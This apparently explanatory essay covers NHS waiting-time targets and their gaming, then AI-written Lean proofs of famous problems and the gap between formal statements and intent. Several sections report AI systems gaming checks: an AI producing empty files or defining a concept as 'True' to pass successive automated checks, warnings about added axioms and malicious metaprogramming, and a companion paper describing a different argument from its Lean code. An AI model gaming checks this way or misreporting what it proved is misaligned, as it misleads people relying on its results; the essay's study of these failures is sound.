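Scotland is a useful comparison because it shared a health policy with England until 1999, when the British government handed control of the Scottish health service to a new administration in Edinburgh. Scotland kept its maximum wait for planned treatment at 12 months until 2003, did not publish results for individual hospitals, and did not threaten their managers.

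*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waiting times changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. For example, if English waits fell by ten days while Scottish waits rose by five, the estimated effect of the targets would be a reduction of 15 days.

| Patients' place in the range of waits | Estimated effect of the targets |
|---|---|
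| Shortest tenth (10th percentile) | 0.9 days longer |
| Shortest quarter (25th percentile) | 1.1 days longer |
| Middle (median) | 1.0 day longer, possibly by chance |
| Longest quarter (75th percentile) | 11.4 days shorter |
| Longest tenth (90th percentile) | 55.4 days shorter |
| Average | 12.7 days shorter |

The targets mostly helped the people who had been waiting longest, which was their purpose, and people with short waits may have waited about a day more. A good part of the 55 days comes from long waits getting longer in Scotland. That part is an effect of the targets only if long waits in England would otherwise have lengthened too, which is plausible because the trends in Wales and Northern Ireland were similar to Scotland's. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), a companion paper by the same researchers, found that the comparison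 with Scotland was sensitive to whether they used published or unpublished data, but English waits improved relative to Scottish ones with either.

Hospitals did not achieve this by treating fewer people. Planned admissions rose by about 11 per cent relative to Scotland, and there was no sign that hospitals were cutting emergency admissions or sending patients home sooner. Waits also did not bunch just below the maximum. The limit dropped by three months each year, so a patient kept waiting until just under one year's limit would soon have exceeded the next.

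Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit if it didn't treat them within the next three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. It also removed about 14 more people from its list and suspended about eight more, so that their waiting time stopped counting. Some of those people had died, gone elsewhere or were not ready for surgery, but a hospital has no obvious honest reason to find more of them when it is close to missing a target. So the targets produced some manipulation, but more real work.

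Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7 per cent. The waiting-time targets probably did not cause this, because death rates were no higher or lower in English hospitals under more pressure than in the rest. The result is better evidence that the targets did no widespread, serious harm to treated patients. It does not cover people who were removed from a list and never treated, and a death rate does not measure harm such as the loss of sight suffered by the 25 patients.

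England was also spending more on health at the time. The results held up when the researchers allowed for this, but they accept that hospitals are probably easier to reorganise when money is plentiful.

### Whether the four-hour limit saved lives

The four-hour target applied to the whole of England, and there are no systematic records of emergency waits from before it began. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, got around this by using the spike at four hours. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, and their method works roughly like this:

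1. Assume that the target made no difference to patients who left within three hours or after more than 6 hours and 40 minutes.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the numbers of those patients, and use it to estimate how many would have left at each time in between if there were no target.
3. Compare this with when patients actually left. The extra patients just before four hours are those whom staff hurried through.
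4. Use similar curves to predict the death rate of everybody who left between three and four hours. This has to allow for the hurried patients, because people who stay longer tend to be sicker.
5. Subtract the predicted death rate from the actual one to get the effect of the target.

The target cut the time that affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those it brought under the four-hour limit. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent, or about four for every 1,000 affected patients. After a year the reduction was only about 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died by then. The number of deaths avoided had shrunk only slightly.

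Hospitals also gamed the target by admitting about 12 per cent more of these patients than they otherwise would have, since admitting a patient stops the clock. The extra admissions did not lead to significantly more procedures or longer stays, so many of them seem to have been made just to meet the target. The extra admissions also raised the cost to the government by about 5 per cent. On the pessimistic assumption that each person saved lived only one more year, the target cost about $43,000 per year of life, just above the $28,000 to $42,000 that Britain normally considers good value.

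Two tests by Gruber and colleagues suggest that the target saved lives by shortening waits rather than by increasing admissions. First, among 36 groups of diagnoses, the target cut waits most for the most serious conditions, and deaths from those conditions also fell most, although admissions for them rose no more than for others. Second, when wards were full, hospitals could admit fewer extra patients, but the target reduced deaths by about as much as on quieter days.

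Another possibility is that the records were false. Staff who make up times tend to favour certain final digits, and by that test fewer than 1 per cent of the records looked wrong. Hospitals also paid large fines for narrowly missing the target, and they could have avoided those fines if they had been free to invent times.

The method's most questionable assumption is that staff did not choose which patients to hurry through according to how ill they were. If patients who suddenly got worse tended to stay past four hours, those who left in time would be healthier than assumed, and the estimate would include lives the target hadn't saved. The hurried patients were about as old as the others and just as likely to have come by ambulance, and they had slightly worse medical histories. This is reassuring, but doctors can see things that are not in the records, so the claim that the target saved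 lives is more credible than the exact figure of a 14 per cent cut in deaths.

Later data also suggest that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased* reports on a study of more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. One extra death occurred for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours after arrival for a bed. Some of these deaths may have had causes other than the wait, since a hospital with long queues may also be short of nurses.

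The four-hour limit was arbitrary, and staff distorted medical decisions to meet it. It still seems to have done good, probably because the easiest way to meet it was often to examine patients and decide what to do with them sooner, which seriously ill people also need. The eye clinic's target lacked this advantage because the hospital could meet it by taking appointments away from existing patients.

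### The failures at Mid Staffordshire

People who blame targets for bad care often cite Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, where many patients suffered appalling treatment between 2005 and 2008. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), under the barrister Robert Francis, mainly blamed the trust's board, which did not listen to patients or staff and tolerated poor standards. Francis wrote that this was "in part" because the board had put acceptable care behind meeting national targets for access to treatment, balancing the budget and gaining foundation trust status, which hospitals had to apply for.

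Money seems to have mattered more than waiting times. The chief executive's main worries were all about the trust's finances, and the board treated a balanced budget as the test of success. An emergency doctor told the inquiry that care fell short because there weren't enough staff. There is some evidence of pressure from the four-hour target, such as a consultant's complaint that the hospital had inappropriately moved a patient to avoid missing it. But the trust's management was already poor by about 2002, and nearly every English hospital had the same waiting-time targets, so the targets alone cannot explain why Stafford was so bad.

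An inquiry into one disaster also can't show what would have happened without the targets. Francis had good evidence that the board neglected care while it pursued other aims, and the targets quite likely contributed. But Propper and colleagues did not find that hospitals under more pressure from the targets generally had more deaths, so Stafford is a poor guide to what the targets did elsewhere.

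The case is much better evidence for Bevan and Hood's point about taking a part for the whole. The trust appeared largely to comply with the official standards of the time, and it won foundation status while patients were suffering. Its death rate had been well above average since 2003, but senior staff blamed errors in how the hospital coded patients' conditions. One consultant said that an outside analysis had reassured them, but the inquiry found no such analysis. The death rate eventually helped expose the hospital, though Francis gives most of the credit to a group of patients and relatives who kept complaining.

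## Computer-checked proof as the goal of mathematics

Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check on a formal proof, whereas English hospitals supplied most of the figures that decided their own star ratings. If the only goal of mathematics is to find out which statements are true, a proof that passes the check is an almost perfect measure of success. But many mathematicians also want to understand why a statement is true, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce checked proofs that nobody understood.

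### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof in Lean needs definitions, a statement and the proof itself. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The top line defines an even number as one that equals 2 × k for some whole number k. The next two lines contain the claim that if a and b are even, so is a + b. The last three lines prove this by taking k and m such that a = 2k and b = 2m, and giving k + m as the number whose double is a + b. The final step calls omega, a program that does routine arithmetic automatically.

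Nobody has to trust omega, or whoever wrote the rest of the proof, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Lean turns the whole proof into one long expression, in which each step applies a definition, an axiom, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem, and the kernel rejects the expression if any step does not follow. It does this much as many programming languages check that nobody has put a word where a number should go, since Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number", and a proof as an object of that type. Subramanian (2026) argues in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that this design suits AI because the kernel can check a proof from an untrusted source.

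When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three standard axioms. A proof can add its own axioms, which is an easy way to cheat, so reviewers have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs meant to help non-experts make such checks and confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language.

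The kernel is itself software, and Lean has had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof, so programmers have written separate kernels in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

Until recently, the main drawback of formal proof was the labour. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this proof follows a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument. It therefore added certainty to a result that number theorists could already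 explain, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis certainty came before explanation.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … when the complex number s has a real part greater than 1. Complex calculus gives exactly one way to extend it smoothly to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

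The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates the number of primes up to x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if Riemann was right, the formula's error is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π) for every x from 2,657 up. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the formula gives about 3,100 too many, well within Schoenfeld's limit of about 92,000. Computers could confirm individual cases like this one, but only a proof could cover every x.

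On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, had explained which questions people should ask about AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

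1. Is the formal statement the right one? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one? Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
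4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers have formal proofs of their own reliability, which show that they will never pass a false proof as long as set theory itself is sound.

The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and an independent kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the proof relied on. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes within sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

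Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is short. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it is undefined.

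*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement well before Alpöge had a proof, which makes it an unusually good target. Alpöge could not adjust the Riemann hypothesis to fit what Claude had proved, whereas some English ambulance trusts could improve their results by changing which calls they classed as life-threatening. Other theorems are harder to specify reliably. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The Xena post estimates that the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which nobody is known to have checked carefully by hand.

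On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. Six kernels accepted the proof. The team also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

### What mathematicians gained on the first day

Mathematicians gained the theorem itself, and every result proved on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true now holds without that assumption. These results include Schoenfeld's limit and Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number is prime, which is fast but might have mistaken some composite numbers for primes if the generalised hypothesis had been false. The practical effect is small, as nearly all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and since 2002 they have had a fast primality test that doesn't depend on it.

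Lean's users also got the answer very quickly. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months before, and according to the newsletter Understanding AI, they were still working through it after Lean's users had certified a proof hundreds of times as long. However, a person who checks 900 pages line by line usually learns how the argument works, and those who compiled Alpöge's files did not.

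Alpöge published only the code and a short note, because a written-out version would have been too long to read. The note sketches the main idea, which comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for an analogous problem about curves over finite number systems. To limit how many points such a curve can have, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes m times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree D can vanish at most D times in total, so there are at most D/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing, so the new proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, an operation from advanced number theory. Alpöge steered the work towards this setting, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

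A specialist can learn from this where to start reading, but it is far from an explanation. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his own summary of them "might make zero sense". ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that no human understood the proof yet.

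Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, stated in the language of classical number theory. The guide doesn't prove any of the 13 outright, so the hardest parts of the argument existed only in Lean.

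### Navier-Stokes: a checked theorem with a different paper

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that it can. The accompanying paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a fluid that starts at rest and whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays limited. OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper.

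A month later, Hansen, Bastounis and Circelli found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the proof in the Lean code does not match the one in the paper. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed this only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

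So the theorem holds. The paper's argument may well be right too, but the Lean code does not verify it. This matters most to people who want to learn from the result. They would read the paper, because it is in English, and might spend weeks on a difficult step, believing that a computer had checked it.

Hansen and colleagues also show, more generally, that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. This rules out a translator that is guaranteed to be right about every text. A particular translation may still be checkable, just as programmers can be sure that many particular programs stop. The finding about OpenAI's paper is the better reason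 for concern, because it involves a famous result that many experts were reading closely.

### Yang-Mills: an announcement that went further than the theorem

Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe the forces between elementary particles. Their calculations agree with experiments, but nobody has shown that the theory makes complete mathematical sense. The Millennium problem asks mathematicians to construct the theory in four-dimensional space-time and prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

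On 26 October OpenAI announced proofs that several such theories exist, including the one that describes how quarks bind together. It said the work also covered the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory, which it called part of the Millennium problem. OpenAI did not publish the proofs but gave them to five physicists, who kept the 1,147-page Yang-Mills argument private while they assessed it. OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians called for the proofs to be released immediately. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit, who has criticised hype in theoretical physics for two decades, complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that nobody could tell from the press release what OpenAI had proved.

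The five physicists later released the Lean code for Yang-Mills, along with their own assessment. Woit then argued that the announcement was "extremely misleading" because of the kind of existence the theorem establishes. One way to construct such a theory is to replace space-time with a grid and make the grid finer and finer. A *compactness* argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but may give very little information about that limit. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some value, but you can't tell from this what the value is, or whether another sequence from the list would close in on a different one.

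In the official description of the problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten say compactness alone does not solve the existence part. The solver must also establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. Woit says OpenAI has not done this. If he is right, the theorem is correct but the press release was wrong to call it part of the prize problem.

Jaffe is one of the five physicists, so at least one member of the group knew about the exclusion. The group has publicly affirmed the result, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have replied to Woit's objection. Woit is a hostile critic, but his objection depends on a published rule. Running Lean again will not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the word "existence" means in a press release.

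### The 722 manuscripts

Most results do not have dozens of volunteers to check them. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Most results took about three hours of computing each.

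About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The Xena post covers 290 results with code. For around 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had described the code only as accompanying the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were finished. But a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper will probably assume that the file proves the main result.

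OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean. More than half of the manuscripts had no code, and the same mistake affected all three, so the missing code could easily be a coincidence.

Checking the code can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the files only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Shorter proofs, such as the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, are much more realistic for outsiders to recheck.

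### What mathematics is for

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, gave the best-known argument that proof is not the final goal of mathematics. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do this. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions on any flat map different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof. Thurston thought this was because they wanted to know why four colours were enough and could not learn that from a long list of cases. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

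Terence Tao made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis in March 2026. According to Understanding AI, he said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between distant subjects. On this view a famous conjecture is a proxy: mathematicians try to prove it because they expect to discover something more useful on the way. This worked well while people had to find the proofs, because they could not prove the conjecture without having the ideas. Alpöge's proof may well contain such ideas, but so far it is too long and rough for anyone to say how useful they are elsewhere. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof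 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Hales puts more weight on certainty. He values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". He announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, but after several years the referees would say only that they were 99 per cent certain of it, so he organised the formal proof to settle the matter. In a worse case, also in 1998, Carlos Simpson found a counterexample to a theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky had published with a colleague several years earlier. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal, went on believing the theorem until 2013, and experiences like this led him to take up formal proof. A mathematician who builds on a false theorem doesn't understand the subject either, so understanding often requires certainty.

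Formalising a proof can also help people to understand it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) discusses Peter Scholze, who, like Hales, turned to formal proof because of doubts about his own work. In late 2020 Scholze asked volunteers to check a theorem in Lean. They finished in 2022, having found a simpler version of one part, and Scholze said he had learned what made his proof work. This happened because people did the formalising and kept asking him questions, and nobody has that experience when an AI system formalises a proof overnight.

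Perhaps AI will explain its proofs too. Sernau's team cut the Riemann proof to a small fraction of its length in five days, and Rubinstein had a partial guide in two. Within hours of the Yang-Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. A model that can find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can probably also answer a graduate student's questions about it at any hour.

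An explanation may not match the proof, however. OpenAI released the Navier-Stokes paper as an ordinary-language companion to the Lean code, but the paper described a different argument. No program checks explanations the way Lean's kernel checks proofs, so a reader who cannot follow the code has no easy way to tell whether an AI's account of it is accurate or merely sounds right. Older computer proofs also show that an explanation doesn't always follow. Fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians still have no proof that a person can check without a computer. That record may be a poor guide, because AI systems are far better at rewriting arguments than anything Appel and Haken had.

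### Whether rewarding checked theorems would distort research

Thurston's essay contains some evidence on this question from long before AI could prove anything. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians had largely left the subject, though it still had plenty of interesting open questions. Some were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning out" the field. Thurston thought one cause was that he had written up his results in a dense formal style, which gave readers the theorems but not the thinking behind them. He thought another was that people had less reason to join a field where somebody else would get the credit for solving the problems.

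Thurston spent much more time explaining his ideas when he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, and he left more of the results for others to prove. That field grew. His account is one person's memory of two subjects, which may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that proving correct theorems quickly can drive people out of a field if nobody helps them understand the results.

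AI companies can now do this to many fields at once. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October complained of labs flooding their subject with papers that people can barely read, and that Buzzard told them the labs were doing only one part of the job. These complaints show that mathematicians are worried, but it is too early to have good data on whether anybody has dropped a research topic or any university has changed how it hires.

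Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an employee with two tasks suggests that rewarding checked proofs would draw effort away from explanation, because checked theorems are easy to count and the quality of an explanation is hard to measure. If universities hired people for their checked theorems, a young mathematician would have little reason to write a good survey or simplify a known proof. Mathematicians have always received most of their credit for proving things first, so this bias is not new, and AI might even reduce it. If a company can produce a theorem for the price of three hours of computing, a university has less reason to pay a professor to produce one and more reason to value people who can choose good questions and explain the answers. The model also suggests giving the two tasks to different workers, which would happen if AI did most of the proving and people concentrated on the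 rest. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding AI results, though funding a workshop is a small effort compared with what the companies put into proving theorems.

People can reasonably disagree about these predictions, but the Clay Mathematics Institute will have to decide fairly soon whether to give Alpöge the $1 million. Its rules require a solver to publish the solution, wait two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Those conditions were a sensible way to find out whether a proof was correct, but Lean took only a day to confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

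## Proofs about software, and the gap between a statement and its intent

The Riemann hypothesis takes a few short lines to state in Lean, and experts had vetted those lines before Claude found a proof. Statements about software are often longer and rarely get this much attention, and the person or AI that writes the proof may also write the statement. If the statement doesn't mean what its author intended, Lean's kernel will still accept a correct proof of it.

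### Two statements that go wrong

Suppose a company wants to prove that its insulin pump always gives the 7 units a doctor prescribed. An engineer means to assume that the dose is above 5 and below 10, but swaps the two limits:

```
theorem gives_prescribed_dose (dose : Nat)
    (h₁ : dose > 10) (h₂ : dose < 5) : dose = 7 := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts this. The theorem covers only doses that are both above 10 and below 5, and there are none, so no dose can contradict it. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so if P is impossible, the statement is true whatever Q is. The engineer could replace 7 with 7,000 and the proof would still pass. If the limits were the right way round, Lean would reject the proof because the dose could be 6, so the slip has hidden a gap in the argument.

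The inconsistency is easy to spot here because the two assumptions are next to each other, but in a large project they may be in different files. The AI researcher Rute (2025) warned that an AI could make a proof look believable by placing inconsistent variables before the theorem, though he said such tricks had been rare so far.

A statement can also go wrong because a familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning. This theorem is supposed to show that nobody can withdraw more money than they have:

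```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 := by
  omega
```

`Nat` is Lean's type for the whole numbers from zero up. Subtracting one `Nat` from another has to return a `Nat`, so by convention the result stops at zero, and 20 − 50 is 0. The theorem is therefore true even for a customer who takes $50 from an account with $20 in it. If the author changes `Nat` to `Int`, which includes negative numbers, the proof fails, as it should.

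Many translation errors do less harm because they make the statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the calculus theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. A translation into Lean can easily leave out the condition that the set is not empty. A function on an empty set has no maximum, so the shortened statement is false and anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck. An error that makes the statement too easy doesn't block a proof, and an AI that searches hard for any proof that compiles is quite likely to find that error.

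### Tao's warnings about AI-written proofs

In February 2026, Tao expected a wave of AI-generated proofs because a group of mathematicians was about to reveal its solutions to ten challenge problems. He wrote that Lean, used correctly, can give extremely high confidence in a result. But if an AI writes the Lean proof without an expert in Lean supervising it, the resulting certificate can be unsatisfactory or even worthless. He listed these ways it can happen:

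- The proof adds axioms beyond the standard three.
- It relies on malicious metaprogramming, which is code that interferes with how Lean processes the file.
- The formal statement contains a subtle error, so that the AI can prove it on a technicality. Tao thought this a particular risk when an AI has also written the statement.

Software can deal with most of the first two. A tool called comparator takes one file with the statement a person trusts and another with the AI's proof, and checks that both contain the same statement. Its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists what this guarantee depends on, including a correct kernel and a sandbox the submitted code cannot escape.

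No such tool can check whether the trusted statement is the right one. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote small Lean files with deliberate flaws. Three of them misused definitions or types, and in one of these 1 counted as a prime number. All three passed every automated check, including a second kernel, so only someone who read the definitions would notice the flaws.

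*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes how researchers had an AI formalise published theorems and kept adding automatic checks. Each check was sensible, but the next file passed it without fully formalising the theorem. At first they required only that the file compile, and the first five results were all empty files. When they required at least one real declaration, the AI defined "congruent number" as `True`. After they tightened the rule again, it produced a correct definition but left out the theorem. Later files had an unproved gap where the check did not look for one, or stated only half of the theorem.

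### A contest with a loophole

On 2 July 2026 zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, opened a public contest in which a bad statement could win. The contest was about *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone show that a computation is correct without revealing its private data. To make such a proof, programmers first turn the computation into a *circuit*, a list of equations that the data must satisfy. Smaller circuits take less computation to use.

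*zk.golf* (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026) is the organisers' account of a circuit-writing competition. They added up the equations and variables in each circuit, and the lowest total won. Entrants also had to supply a Lean proof that their circuit met a specification the organisers had written. Because of these proofs, anyone could enter, including AI models, and nobody had to read the circuits.

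A circuit has to be *sound*, meaning that nobody can use it to prove a false claim. The smallest sound circuit contains a single equation, 1 = 0, which nobody can satisfy, so nobody can prove anything with it, true or false. The contest's organisers anticipated this kind of cheating and also required circuits to be *complete*, meaning that somebody with a true claim can always prove it. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen wrote that the two requirements together "exactly pin down" the right circuit.

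However, both requirements have the form "if P, then Q", where P includes assumptions about the inputs. An entrant called QED Audit found a loophole in the verification and took over the leaderboard. It seems to have made P false in every case, though the details are unclear from secondhand accounts of its explanation on X. If so, its circuits were sound and complete for the same reason that the insulin pump always gave 7 units, and didn't need to compute anything.

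QED Audit explained the trick publicly, so this looks more like a demonstration than an attempt to deceive, and the only damage was to a leaderboard. But the organisers are specialists who had published a correct warning about a very similar trick, and they still missed this one. Honestly optimising a circuit can perhaps reduce its resource use by a few per cent, while finding a loophole in the statement can eliminate nearly all of it, so ranking entries by resource use rewards people for looking for loopholes.

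### An Erdős problem that was easier than intended

A statement can also be wrong before anyone translates it into Lean. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a website collects. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved number 124 on the site and wrote its proof in Lean.

The problem is about sums of powers. The powers of 3, 4 and 7, listed together in order, begin 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, with three 1s because each number to the power of zero is 1. The question is whether you can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding entries from the list, using each at most once. Erdős asked this about any set of starting numbers that meets a certain condition, which 3, 4 and 7 do.

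Brown's criterion, a known result, settles this version. If the entries so far can make every total up to S, and the next entry is no bigger than S + 1, then adding it leaves no gaps in the totals. The three 1s make every total up to 3, so the next entry can be as large as 4, and it is 3. Every later entry also meets this condition.

The harder version leaves out the 1s. The list then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and you can't make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The question becomes whether the gaps ever stop, and you can no longer answer it with Brown's criterion.

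Erdős stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them, which turned it into the easy version. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Tao said that nobody noticed this until the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, which found a solution within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion among Lean users, Nguyễn and Buzzard (2025) were more cautious than much of the publicity. Within an hour of hearing about the proof, Buzzard asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right.

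Alexeev believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the problem on the website, which followed what Erdős had written. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, had already worked hard to find the most sensible reading of Erdős's vaguer problems. Comparing the Lean code with the English text would therefore not have revealed the mistake, and somebody had to ask why Erdős would have found the problem interesting.

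### How often AI mistranslates mathematics

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI changes the meaning of a statement when translating it into Lean. The researchers had several AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. When a translation compiled, two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared it with the original, and the researchers accepted it only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. GPT-5.2 was also one of the translators, so it graded its own work. For the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

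| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

When GPT-5.2 was given Lean's compiler errors and allowed to try again, the number of faithful translations rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the comparison also rose, from 9 to 76. Compiling is a proxy for being right, and when the model revised its code to make it compile, it sometimes changed the claim.

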